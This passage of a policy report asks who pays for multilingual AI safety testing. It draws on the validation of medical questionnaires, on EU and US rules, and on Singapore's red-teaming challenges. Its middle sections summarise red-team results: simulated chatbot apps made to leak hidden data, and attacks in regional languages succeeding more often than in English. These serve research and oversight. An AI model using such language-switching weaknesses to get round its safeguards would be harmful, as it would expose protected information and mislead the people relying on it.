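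The EU could still write language skills into the rules for outside evaluators. In June 2026, the AI Office invited specialists to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications that such evaluators should have. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asked for experience in evaluating models or a record of influential work on AI governance, and didn't mention languages.

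### Language rules for online platforms

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law that regulates online platforms, already includes language requirements for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must consider linguistic aspects when they assess the risks of their services. They must also report how many people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each.

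A similar rule for AI developers could require them to report how many speakers of each language had rated a model's answers and how often the automated judge had agreed with them. Developers that already test would have these figures, so reporting them would take almost no extra work. The others would have to report zeros, which would be embarrassing. But the rule on moderators only requires platforms to report their staff, not to hire any, and it covers only the EU's official languages. These do not include Arabic or Turkish, which have many speakers in Europe.

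The Act is also clearer than the Code about who pays. Very large platforms must undergo and pay for an independent audit every year, and they pay the Commission an annual fee toward the cost of supervision. EU law therefore has a precedent for making technology companies pay for outside scrutiny, including scrutiny they don't control.

### The United States and South Korea

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes a list of the languages the model supports. The law doesn't link this list to testing in those languages. The list puts the developer's claim on record, which helps a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model in Vietnamese. A later rule could easily use the list to require tests in every supported language, but developers would then have the same reason to shorten it as under Microsoft's proposal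 in Europe.

New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act also make companies responsible for managing the risks of very powerful models, so companies are the first to pay for testing. South Korea's regulator has reason to want tests in Korean, since many attempts at manipulation in the joint exercise worked in Korean but not in English.

In the US, companies that signed an accord with the White House have to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. A company that hires its own auditor pays for the audit and has a say in what the auditor examines. An audit in several languages costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing, so a company left to decide has reason to have the audit done only in English.

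## How medicine validates translated questionnaires, and who pays

Drug companies have a language problem similar to AI developers', and they have paid to deal with it for more than 20 years. A company that tests a drug in ten countries often asks patients to fill in a questionnaire about how they feel. It can't combine their answers if a question means different things in different languages. Researchers handle this through *linguistic validation*, a documented procedure for checking that a translated questionnaire means the same as the original. The *sponsor*, the company or institution that runs and funds a clinical trial, normally pays for this, although US regulators only recommend the procedure.

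### Why trials ask the patients

No blood test measures pain or nausea, and doctors often misjudge them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the EU, and its *Appendix 2 to the guideline on the evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2016) cites research showing that clinicians miss or underestimate a large proportion of the side effects that patients feel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises sponsors to use a questionnaire for anything that patients know best themselves. According to its *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009), results from a reliable questionnaire in a sound trial can support a claim on the drug's label, for example that the drug relieves the symptoms of a disease.

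Sponsors often pool the answers from all countries. Suppose a drug improves a pain score by 10 points on average, but 30% of the patients have a translation so bad that their answers don't reflect the improvement (both figures are invented). The average improvement in the data is then only 7 points. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to 1/effect², so the sponsor would need about twice as many patients, or (10/7)² times the original number, to detect the smaller effect with the same certainty. With the planned number of patients, the trial could fail even though the drug works. The FDA likewise says that an unreliable questionnaire can hide a real benefit, but is unlikely to make a useless drug look good.

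A bad translation therefore mostly hurts the sponsor, which is probably a large part of why companies pay for good ones. Questions about side effects are an exception. If Polish patients don't recognize the word for dizziness, fewer of them report it, and the drug looks safer than it is. A regulator can't rely on the sponsor's self-interest to get those questions translated well.

### The ten steps

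*Principles of Good Practice for the Translation and Cultural Adaptation Process* (Wild, Grove and colleagues, 2005) sets out the best-known procedure. They wrote it for ISPOR, a professional society for research on health economics and patient outcomes, after comparing 12 existing sets of guidelines. Until then, practitioners had used different methods and terminology. Some used "pilot testing" to mean a trial run with five or six patients, while others meant one with 30 to 40.

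The following example shows how a team might use Wild and colleagues' ten steps to translate the question "How much difficulty do you have walking one block?" into Swahili for a trial in Kenya. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) mentions "walking a block" as something a questionnaire on mobility might ask about. The problems the translators encounter are invented.

1. *Preparation.* A project manager, usually at a research company, asks the questionnaire's owner for permission and for an explanation of each question. The owner explains that a block stands for a short walk outdoors, about 100 meters. The manager also recruits a main contact in Kenya, a Swahili speaker with a background in health or social science.
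2. *Forward translation.* Two native speakers translate the question separately into everyday language. One thinks of an apartment block and writes "walking past one building". The other writes "walking to the next road".
3. *Reconciliation.* The translators and the manager compare the two versions and settle on "walking to the next road".
4. *Back translation.* A native English speaker who has never seen the questionnaire translates the Swahili back into English.
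5. *Back translation review.* The manager compares the result with the original and asks how far away the next road is. In a village it may be two kilometers, so the manager and the Kenyan contact change the wording to "walking 100 meters".
6. *Harmonization.* The manager compares the Swahili version with those in other languages. The Hindi team has written "a short walk", which is too vague, and changes it to 100 meters as well.
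7. *Cognitive debriefing.* An interviewer tries out the questionnaire on five to eight people in Kenya who resemble the trial's patients in age, sex, education and diagnosis, and asks them what each question means. Two of them can't picture 100 meters.
8. *Review and finalization.* The manager and the Kenyan contact add "about the length of a football field".
9. *Proofreading.* A native speaker corrects the remaining spelling and grammar mistakes.
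10. *Final report.* The manager describes the method and every decision, so that the next team can see how a block turned into a football field.

Two translators are better than one because their disagreements show where a question is ambiguous. Back translation lets a manager who speaks no Swahili check the Swahili version. But it would have missed the problem with "the next road", because the phrase translates back into good English and only someone who knew Kenyan villages could tell that the distance was wrong.

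Wild and colleagues leave some choices open. Back translators can work literally, which suits questions about symptoms, or aim for the general meaning, which suits questions about quality of life. For harmonization, some practitioners hold one meeting with a representative of each language. Wild and colleagues did not require this because many clients couldn't afford it, and they accept a cheaper method in which the manager passes solutions from one team to the next.

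The evidence that the ten steps work is thin. In *The Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, a reply to Wild and colleagues, McKenna called the steps a synthesis of opinions without scientific support and objected that they include no meaningful test of the finished translation. Wild and colleagues acknowledged that published research hadn't shown any one approach to be superior, and they planned to look for such evidence.

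Part of McKenna's criticism seems too harsh, since interviews with patients do test a translation, though weakly. If one patient in ten misunderstands a question, the chance that all eight interviewees understand it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With five interviewees it is 59%. Interviews with so few patients reliably catch only mistakes that would confuse a large share of patients.

Once many people have filled in the questionnaire, a statistical check can find more problems. Analysts test whether patients with the same overall mobility answer a question differently depending on their language. The FDA suggests this check when interviews or other evidence point to a difference between groups. It needs far more than eight people, so it can't replace the interviews at the start. Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea for safety prompts.

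### What regulators require, and what they recommend

The ten steps are not law. The FDA states that the word "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, not a requirement. It recommends that sponsors show that every language version used in a trial measures the same thing about equally well, and says it will review how they translated the questionnaire. Its list of documents to submit has four items on translation:

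- a description of the translation process
- a description of the tests with patients, any problems specific to the language or culture, and the reasons for the team's decisions
- copies of the translations
- evidence that the translations measure as well as the original

The binding requirement is that a drug's label must not be false or misleading. A sponsor may use another translation method or submit weaker evidence, but the FDA can then reject the claim on the label. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to follow the recommendations, even though no rule requires anyone to translate anything.

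The FDA's 2025 guidance is also nonbinding. In it, the FDA advises sponsors to follow best practices for translation and cites Wild and colleagues and two later publications. The FDA includes translation among the modifications that may call for new evidence, and asks for more evidence where there is more doubt. It also advises against first using a new or heavily modified questionnaire in the trial meant to win approval, because by then it may be too late to fix it. The 2025 guidance hasn't formally replaced the older one, which the FDA still listed as final in May 2026.

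European guidance is less detailed. The EMA says questionnaires in cancer trials must be acceptably reliable and valid, but its 2016 document sets out broad principles and doesn't cover how to validate a questionnaire. The agency's draft *Reflection paper on patient experience data* (2025), released in September, describes existing EU guidelines as "either fragmented or outdated". It also leaves out detailed methods, but says regulators are more likely to rely on data collected and validated with robust methods. Comments closed in January 2026, and *Emerging topics from PED reflection paper consultation* (Gonzalez Quevedo, 2026) gave 2026 as the planned year for the final version.

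Until there is more detailed guidance, the EMA offers to discuss plans with sponsors in advance. It can also "qualify" a new method by publishing an opinion confirming that the method suits a particular use. Other sponsors can then rely on that opinion, so one team's work may save many others from having to prove the same thing.

### Who pays

Wild and colleagues call whoever commissions a translation the "client". In a drug company's trial, the client is the sponsor, which usually hires a research company to manage the work. Each language needs at least a contact in the country, a second translator, a back translator and five to eight interviewees. The contact can also translate, interview and proofread, and one project manager can look after several languages.

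The questionnaires are short. The EMA relays experts' advice that patients should need no more than 20 minutes to complete them at the start of a trial. Suppose there are 40 questions and each takes 15 minutes to translate, as for the AI prompts in the earlier worked example. Two forward translations and one back translation then take 30 hours. If eight interviews take 16 hours, and the reviews, proofreading and report take 30, the total is 76 hours, or $7,600 per language at $100 an hour. The hours and the wage are guesses, and the figure excludes any license fee, but the amount is small for a company that runs trials in several countries.

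The first step includes getting permission from the questionnaire's owner, because the questionnaire may be under copyright. Wild and colleagues found that clients had often not done this before they ordered a translation. The owner can refuse, or can charge a fee that recovers some of the cost of writing the questionnaire. Someone who openly publishes a set of AI safety prompts gives up that income. A working group of the International Society for Quality of Life Research, co-chaired by Bradley, is preparing guidelines on copyright in medical questionnaires (Bradley, 2026).

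Research organizations, as well as companies, own questionnaires. One such owner is EORTC, a European cancer research organization, which published a translation procedure in 1998 that was one of the 12 Wild and colleagues compared. An owner that keeps all the translations in one place can offer the Polish version to every later trial, so only the first trial has to pay for the translation. The FDA encourages similar sharing. It wants sponsors to cooperate on new questionnaires before they start competing, partly so that the patients who helped develop them don't have to repeat the work for each company.

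Academic researchers often contribute their own time. In *Swedish Translation and Cultural Adaptation of the Head and Neck Patient Symptom Checklist*, the team got permission by email from the questionnaire's developer and publisher. Two of the researchers made the forward translations, and a bilingual translator put the result back into English. Using researchers as translators is much cheaper than hiring professionals, whom Wild and colleagues recommend for the second and any later forward translation. But it works only in languages that have researchers with the time and interest.

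Wild and colleagues wrote the standard without direct funding, though ISPOR helped with things like meeting space. The seven of them worked at research companies, a research center, a university and Pfizer. The research companies may earn money from a thorough procedure, while Pfizer has to pay for it. This mix of interests may explain why the group allowed cheaper options.

### Patients whom trials leave out

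The FDA asks about a translation only if people in the trial will use it, so a sponsor that enrolls no Vietnamese speakers doesn't need a Vietnamese questionnaire. Suppose a US trial needs 600 patients and 2% of eligible patients speak only Vietnamese. At the estimated $7,600, a translation would cost about $633 for each of those 12 patients, and the trial would also need interpreters and translated consent forms. It may be cheaper to recruit 12 English speakers instead.

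In *Evaluating the frequency of English language requirements in clinical trial eligibility criteria*, Muthukumar, Morrell and Bierer (2021) looked at how often US trials require English. They searched the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov for trials that started in 2019 or 2020, used a program to find the words "English" and "Spanish", and read the passages it found. For four diseases, they also read the full protocols of a smaller group of trials, some of which had started before 2019.

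| Trials | Number | Required English | Mentioned translation or another language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 14,367 | 19.0% | 2.7% |
| Federally funded | 2,585 | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| Industry-funded | 5,286 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Covid-19 | 611 | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Depression (with protocol) | 67 | 52.2% | 7.5% |
| Diabetes (with protocol) | 85 | 29.4% | 15.3% |
| Breast cancer (with protocol) | 70 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
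| Prostate cancer (with protocol) | 55 | 7.3% | 14.5% |

Federally funded trials required English more than five times as often as industry-funded ones, so the exclusions can't be explained simply by drug companies trying to save money. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that industry trials are often better funded and more international, and so may have less reason to mention translation. A company that also runs its trial in Mexico already has a Spanish questionnaire, while a university researcher with a fixed grant might have to pay for one. Muthukumar and colleagues propose that funders allow grants to cover translation costs.

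About 94% of the industry trials mentioned no language, but they weren't necessarily open to everyone. A hospital without a translated consent form can turn people away without a written rule. The registry also omits some written rules. Of 135 trials whose registry entries or protocols required English, 42 had the requirement only in the protocol.

*Analysis of eligibility criteria in Alzheimer's and related dementias clinical trials* found that 93 of 196 trials had language restrictions in their exclusion criteria, and 82 of those accepted only people proficient in English. Another 42 trials had a language requirement in their grant applications but not in their exclusion criteria, so at least 69% of the trials restricted participation by language. The funders presumably read these applications and paid for the trials anyway, so public money alone doesn't make research multilingual.

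English requirements have become more common. *Language eligibility criteria and enrolled racial and ethnic composition* (Tolas, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined 44,487 US-only trials with posted results. The share that required English rose from 7.4% of trials starting in 2010 to 26.2% of those starting in 2023, though some of the increase may come from researchers describing their criteria more fully. Only 1.8% of all the trials stated that people could take part in another language, which was almost always Spanish.

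Tolas and colleagues found that the odds of a participant being Hispanic were 15% lower in trials that required English, as were the odds of a participant being Asian, after adjusting for factors such as the disease and the local population. If 15% of participants would otherwise be Hispanic (an invented baseline), the share would fall to about 13%. In trials that accommodated another language, the odds of a participant being Hispanic were more than three times as high. But researchers who want Hispanic participants are also more likely to offer Spanish, so the whole difference can't be attributed to translation.

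British trials have a similar record. *Language-related eligibility criteria in UK randomised trials* (Isaacs, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 trials on depression or type 2 diabetes, all funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder. Half had an explicit language requirement, and only one mentioned translation or interpreting. Since November 2024, the institute has made inclusion a condition of funding. The reviewed trials are too old to show whether this works, but the condition gives researchers a reason to budget for other languages from the start.

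Language requirements seem to be most common where the research depends most on language. In the US figures, over half of the depression trials required English but only 7% of the prostate cancer trials did, probably because cancer researchers can often rely on scans and laboratory results. In Britain, 63% of trials of talking therapies for depression had a language requirement, compared with 27% of trials of drugs, devices or surgery. The word "depression" is also hard to translate, and Isaacs and colleagues note that many South Asian languages have no direct equivalent.

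Muthukumar and colleagues accept that a trial may have to exclude people temporarily if a questionnaire exists only in English, but they don't accept the cost of translation as a scientific reason for excluding them. The temporary exclusion can last, however. For example, no trial enrolls Vietnamese speakers because there is no Vietnamese questionnaire, and nobody pays for the questionnaire because no trial enrolls Vietnamese speakers. Some trials compromise by letting people who can't read English join but skip the questionnaires. These patients can get the treatment, but researchers learn nothing from them about how they feel.

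### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In a drug trial, a questionnaire is a tool for measuring the drug's effects. In AI safety testing, the prompts and rating guide correspond to the questionnaire, and the model corresponds to the drug. Linguistic validation can show that a Swahili test measures the same thing as the English one, but a model can still fail a perfectly translated test.

A drug also acts on the body the same way whatever language the patient speaks. When a trial of a blood pressure drug leaves out Vietnamese speakers, they unfairly lose a chance of treatment, and doctors learn less about how the drug affects their lives. The drug will probably still lower their blood pressure, though. An AI model's behavior can change with the language, as the Japanese results in the joint exercise showed. A rule that required evidence only for the languages in a developer's own tests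 would therefore leave a bigger gap in AI than a similar rule does in medicine.

Questionnaires change slowly, if at all, and sponsors don't have to repeat the full validation after every change. According to the FDA, changing the order of the questions or moving them from paper to a screen can alter people's answers, but a small change may need only a small study. Its newer guidance is less strict about the move to screens, because research has since found that paper and electronic versions generally give comparable results. AI developers have no similar body of research showing which updates leave a model's behavior in Swahili unchanged, so Swahili speakers have to rate the answers again for each new model.

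A sponsor also knows which languages it needs before the trial begins, because it chooses the countries and the patients. A chatbot developer doesn't choose its users. It can see afterwards which languages they write in, unless it has released the model for download, as Meta did with the one behind Jacaranda's service. A questionnaire with 40 items needs 40 good translations, but a chatbot gets a much wider range of questions, and nobody can list everything a pregnant woman might ask.

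The biggest difference is that poor translation can hurt the drug company that paid for it. The company risks missing a real benefit of its drug, and the FDA can refuse a claim that rests on weak evidence. An AI developer that skips safety testing in Swahili still earns money from Swahili speakers, and in most countries it needs nobody's approval to release a model. Drug companies pay for translation because they want something in return, so AI developers probably won't pay for testing unless somebody gives them a similar reason.

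### What could carry over

The ten steps would be easiest to apply to the tests themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a back translation would probably have exposed the mistranslated Bengali prompt about warming up a car. A second forward translation could have revealed mistakes by the one speaker who corrected the Telugu prompts in the joint exercise.

Putting every prompt through the full procedure would be expensive. For the 699 prompts in the joint exercise, a second translation and a back translation would each take about 175 hours at 15 minutes per prompt. At $18 an hour, together they would add $6,300 and roughly double the cost of the worked example, and professional translators charge more. A sensible compromise would be to use all ten steps for the rating guide, where one mistake can affect every score, and for perhaps 50 of the most important prompts. The rest could get a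 cheaper check.

A language model could make the back translations almost for free, but testers should be careful. Wild and colleagues want a back translator who has never seen the original. A model may have been trained on a published English prompt, and might reproduce the correct wording even from a faulty Swahili version. New or secret prompts avoid this problem.

Interviews with users could be even more valuable than back translation. A deployer such as Jacaranda could show a model's answer about swelling to five to eight expectant mothers and ask what they would do next. If three would stay at home with symptoms of pre-eclampsia, the answer is dangerous even if every sentence is correct. Raters who only mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable could miss this. The interviews cost little, but they cover only a few answers and would miss rare misunderstandings.

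Developers could also copy the final report. If a system card included the translated prompts, the translation method, the number of speakers who had checked them and the reasons for any changes, outsiders could judge how far to trust a result in Hindi. Dangerous prompts would have to stay secret, but the method could still be public. Researchers in medicine already review translation methods. *Improving health-related quality of life instrument translation into South African languages* compared published translations with the steps of Wild and colleagues and an older guideline, and marked each stage as done properly, not done properly or unclear. Someone could review developers' safety tests in the same way quickly, because so few developers describe their translations at all.

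Regulators could likewise require AI developers to support their claims with evidence. A developer that advertised its model as safe for medical questions in Swahili would have to show that evidence. As with limiting tests to supported languages, though, a developer could avoid the requirement by no longer making the claim. A sponsor loses a selling point when it makes no claim, but an AI developer could say nothing about safety in the language and keep its Swahili users.

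To avoid this, a rule could depend on use instead of claims or enrollment. A developer might have to test its model in a language once 100,000 people a month used the model in that language (an invented threshold). It could then avoid testing only by blocking the language or limiting the number of users, and either would cost it money. Such a rule would not cover a language with 5,000 speakers, and it would be hard to apply to models that people download. But for widely spoken languages such as Swahili and Bengali, it would close the kind of loophole that lets medical trials leave patients out.

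Buyers and funders can act without a new law. A health ministry could refuse to use a chatbot until the developer supplied something like the FDA's four items on translation for each of the country's main languages. The developer would probably raise its price to cover some of the cost. A single clinic has too little bargaining power to make such a demand. A foundation that pays for an AI health service could follow the British funder and make testing in the users' languages a condition of the grant. It should then include the cost of that testing in the grant budget, as Muthukumar and colleagues propose for translation in trials. Otherwise the deployer would have to take the money from the service itself.

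## Testing paid for by governments

A health ministry can require a developer to provide test evidence, but governments can also organize tests themselves. Singapore has published a lot of detail about how this works. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the digital industry, has run two international red-teaming challenges, one on bias in 2024 and one on data leaks in 2026.

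### Looking for bias in nine countries

In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organizes AI tests, brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries together in Singapore. Most knew more about language and culture than about AI. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the four models tested: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23, and SEA-LION, a model that the national program AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages.

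Testers had to make requests an ordinary user might make, without trying to trick the model. One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which the tester flagged as racial stereotyping. Someone translating an English test would probably not have thought of this request. Participants had voted beforehand on which kinds of bias mattered most in their countries. Those from India ranked caste first, and those from South Korea included physical appearance in their top three.

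When testers thought an answer was biased, they flagged it, and annotators decided whether to accept it as a failure:

| Part of the challenge | Flagged answers | Accepted as failures | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On site, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| On site, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| On site, total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

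IMDA emphasizes that regional languages made up 69.4% of the accepted failures on site (927 of 1,335), and takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But that share depends on how many answers testers flagged in each language. Regional languages made up 62.5% of the flagged answers, so they would have made up 62.5% of the failures even if annotators had accepted flagged answers at the same rate in English and regional languages.

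The acceptance rates cover only the answers that testers flagged, so they don't measure how often the model failed either. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts in Thai and 100 in English, and flags 10 answers in Thai and 40 in English. If annotators accept 7 of the flagged Thai answers and 20 of the English ones, the acceptance rate is 70% in Thai and 50% in English, even though the model failed almost three times as often in English.

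Differences between annotators may explain part of the gap. IMDA's staff graded the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for its regional language. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report*, written by two participants, this annotator was the sixth member of the national delegation, so the annotators were grading their own teammates in a contest with team prizes. They may have been generous, or may just have understood the stereotypes better than IMDA's staff understood the English ones.

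After the contest, the teams from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore said that harmful answers were easier to get in English. The other five teams said they were easier to get in their own languages. But IMDA lists Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore among the countries with relatively high success rates in the regional language. These findings can both be true because the success rate measures how often annotators agreed with testers, not how hard the testers had to work.

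The challenge still gives good evidence that these models produced stereotypes in everyday use. The 45 testers on site found about 30 accepted failures each in half a day. Most (86.1%) took a single prompt, although the scoring encouraged this by giving one-prompt successes the most points.

### Data leaks in 14 countries

In January 2026, IMDA and Terra Systems, a private IT and security company, invited testers from 14 countries to Singapore. IMDA cites more than 80 experts, though its report lists 68 testers. They had three hours to make seven simulated AI apps reveal hidden information, working half the time in English and half in a regional language.

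IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, compares one participant's results in English and Khmer, the national language of Cambodia. The participant took 1.09 hours to get an app to leak in English, but got the same app to leak instantly in Khmer. The full report, IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, lists 58 attempts in English and one in Khmer.

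This comparison is striking, but it covers only one person and one app. At the English rate of one success in 58 attempts, the chance of succeeding on the first try is less than 2%. However, 68 testers and seven apps make 476 pairs of results to choose from, so one or more such flukes would not be surprising. The apps were also erratic. In another example from the report, an app revealed nothing when asked a question in Khmer, then revealed everything when asked the same question in the next run, although only the hidden text had changed.

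The success rates for all testers are better evidence. IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories. In two of them, attempts succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, at 59% against 48% and 53% against 22%. In a third, the rates were almost equal, at 47% and 46%. In the fourth, which relied on social conventions such as politeness and authority, attempts succeeded less often in regional languages, at 26% against 38%. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that the apps were "far more secure" in English, which overstates these results.

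The regional rates are averages across countries, so a country with few attempts counts as much as one with many. Both halves of the contest also used the same apps, so testers could reuse in the second half what they had learned in the first. IMDA doesn't say which half came first.

The Vietnamese team solved the easy tasks in Vietnamese within 30 minutes, but its approach didn't work nearly as well on apps in other regional languages, such as Malay. If weaknesses differ this much between languages, a government can't assume that results in one language hold for its neighbors' languages, which raises the cost of testing.

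### Who paid for the challenges

IMDA's reports on the two challenges give no budget, but they do show who contributed what:

| Contributor | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDA | Organization, 23 annotators | Organization |
| Outside partner | Humane Intelligence: testing platform, training, analysis | Terra Systems: challenge design, analysis |
| Developers | Models; talks by Meta and Google | Models from AI Singapore and Google |
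| Partner institutes in each country | Help in finding experts | Choice of testers, checks of translations |

It is unclear whether IMDA paid its outside partners, though a private company like Terra Systems rarely does this much work for free. The 2024 report thanks seven developers, including three whose own models were not among the four tested: Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. Those three may have provided computing power. Neither report mentions money from a developer.

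Testers seem to have received little. In 2024, the top three individuals, all from China, won prizes, as did the teams from China, India and South Korea. The 2026 prizes were "token". The University of Tokyo report describes the hotel and a welcome dinner but doesn't specify who paid for flights or whether testers got a fee. *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the 54 participants as representing academic and research institutions. Their employers presumably kept paying their salaries, so universities and public research bodies in countries like Vietnam and Indonesia probably bore part of the cost.

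At $18 an hour, two eight-hour days of testing by 54 people come to about $15,600. If flights and hotels cost $1,500 (an invented figure) for each of the 48 foreign visitors, travel came to $72,000, several times as much as the testing itself. The online participants, who needed no flights, found only about six accepted failures each, but their total of 1,887 was more than the experts found on site.

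IMDA calls annotation the most difficult part of the project. Annotators struggled to finish on time, and IMDA advises future organizers to plan for the cost from the start. It is also exploring ways to automate the tests.

Other governments have been involved in contests with more prize money. The UK's AI safety institute and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in spring 2025 that awarded $171,800, according to Gray Swan (2025). That is about $2.80 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks. Prizes on this scale attract skilled attackers, but they won't bring in speakers of Lao unless the organizers set aside some of the money for Lao.

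### How public money chooses languages

Vij and colleagues report that the AI safety institutes chose the languages for their joint exercise from those for which they had native speakers. A language without an institute of its own in the network, such as Telugu, therefore depends on other countries having people who speak it, and nobody was responsible for finding those people.

The languages a government can test aren't necessarily the ones that need testing most. Australia's institute was responsible for Mandarin, which developers already have commercial reasons to test, and the exercise included none of Australia's Indigenous languages. Australia had help from researchers at five organizations, including the national science agency and a university, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

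In Singapore's challenges, each country tested one regional language on site, always a national or official one. India tested Hindi, which Anthropic also tests. Indonesia tested Indonesian and not Javanese, although Javanese has tens of millions of speakers and was one of the languages in which OpenAI's models often did worst in Zhang and colleagues' study. Singapore tested Malay. Tamil, another of its official languages, appeared only in the online round in 2024.

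IMDA tried to match each country with models that officially supported its language. Only SEA-LION's developer listed Malay as a supported language, yet Malaysia and Singapore each tested three models. The relatively high success rates in Malay may therefore partly reflect the use of models that did not officially support it.

Governments have still paid for testing in languages that developers neglect. In 2026 IMDA added Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Filipino because their countries joined the challenge. None of the developers' published safety tests described earlier named any of these four. A language seems to benefit more from having a state that takes part than from having many speakers. A national institute is unlikely to have a staff member who is fluent in the language with 5,000 speakers, so it would have to hire someone from the community.

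### What governments fund

India spends most of its large public AI budget on building AI. In 2024, the government approved the IndiaAI Mission with 103.7 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) cites an analysis that puts computing subsidies at more than 40% of the mission's budget. He argues that computing gets cheaper without public help and that India should put more money into data in its many languages. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the mission had selected 20 Indian models for support and approved subsidized computing for 237 projects.

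Testing in India lags behind. In 2025 IMDA wrote that IndiaAI, the government's AI hub, wanted to run a similar challenge in languages beyond Hindi. But in October 2026 a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur still pointed to a lack of home-grown benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). An opinion article that month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that if India did not get its own institute, others would decide what AI safety means for developing countries.

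India could afford more. It has 22 scheduled languages. At the earlier estimate of $9,850 per language, wages for testing one model in all of them for a year would be about $217,000, which is less than 0.1% of the mission's average yearly budget.

The Indian government is also starting to invest in AI companies. Its IndiaAI Mission led a $27 million seed round in Soket AI, which had just released a model designed to understand more than 100 languages (Business Standard, *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI*, December 1, 2026). Soket also signed the New Delhi commitments on multilingual evaluation. Adapting the 699 prompts and rating the model's answers would cost about $480,000 for 100 languages, or less than 2% of the money raised. As the lead investor, the government could make such tests a condition of its funding without any new law.

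Kenya contributes mainly people to the institutes' joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports on these exercises as evidence of who did what. Kenya's institute annotated answers and later designed fraud tasks, and its staff co-authored the report on agents. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models.

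It is unclear how much the Kenyan government spends on this, but its share of the multilingual exercise can't have cost much in wages. At $8.75 an hour, adapting the prompts and having one person rate both models' answers would cost about $2,300.

Singapore has done the most to offer its testing to others. Besides the challenges, it runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where organizations can have their AI products tested. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a major Thai bank, entered a chatbot meant to explain staff benefits. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. An IMDA official told GovInsider that when a tester asked in Thai about the stock market, the chatbot named particular securities in a way that could pass for investment advice. A developer testing only the underlying model would probably have missed this, because naming securities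 is a failure only in a chatbot that isn't supposed to discuss them.

### The case for public payment

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for public testing. It argues that developers, companies that build on their models, and public bodies share the duty to make AI safe. But most people who can run expert tests on a large scale work for developers. Smaller companies often assume that the model they build on is safe, and public bodies have rarely thought of testing as their job.

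Kennedy and colleagues want public bodies to help close this gap by recruiting testers from the whole population. They discuss the first Singapore challenge and two American pilots from 2024. For one pilot, the US standards institute NIST opened enrollment to every adult resident, and 457 people signed up to test AI systems that planned meals, gave travel advice and recommended films. The other, held at a security conference, drew its testers from the 30 best performers in the first. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events bring in testers who know local norms, give the public a say in what gets tested, and help small companies that can't afford their own tests.

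The paper gives no costs, although it calls the model scalable. Several authors work for IMDA or Humane Intelligence, which organize such events and have an interest in holding more. The paper also better supports governments organizing tests than paying for them, since a government could run a test and charge developers for it.

Their stronger argument is about local knowledge. The prison dialogue and the Indian team's focus on caste both came from people who knew what to look for, and a national institute can find such people more easily than a company in California.

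A government doesn't sell Claude or Llama, so it has less reason than their developers to hide bad results. But Singapore had a conflict of interest in both challenges, because its AI program supplied one of the partner institutes and also developed SEA-LION, one of the models tested. In 2024, IMDA hid the models' names from the testers, which made it harder to favor one. India would face a similar conflict if it tested Soket's model.

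Governments also need developers' cooperation, which may affect what governments publish. IMDA broke down the 2024 results by type of bias but not by model, and the institutes called the models in their multilingual exercise A and B. As a result, hospitals and ministries can't learn from these taxpayer-funded tests which model to avoid. Developers could use the published prompts and methods for free.

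### Would poorer countries subsidize foreign companies?

The two models in that exercise came from Google and Mistral, a French company. When Kenya's institute checked them in Swahili, Kenyan public employees helped find faults in the products of much richer foreign companies. If a company earns money from Swahili speakers, safety testing is arguably one of its business costs, and Kenya's taxpayers would subsidize its shareholders by paying for it.

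One such contribution of $2,300 is a very small subsidy, but it would grow if governments tested regularly. With four releases a year, paying two people at the same wage to rate one model's answers would cost about $3,300 a year per language. Testing ten models in five languages would cost $163,000 a year. The same speakers could instead test services such as Jacaranda's, where a bad answer is more likely to harm a Kenyan.

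Public testing may also give developers a reason to test less themselves. A company that expects the Kenyan government to test every release in Swahili can spend its own money on other languages.

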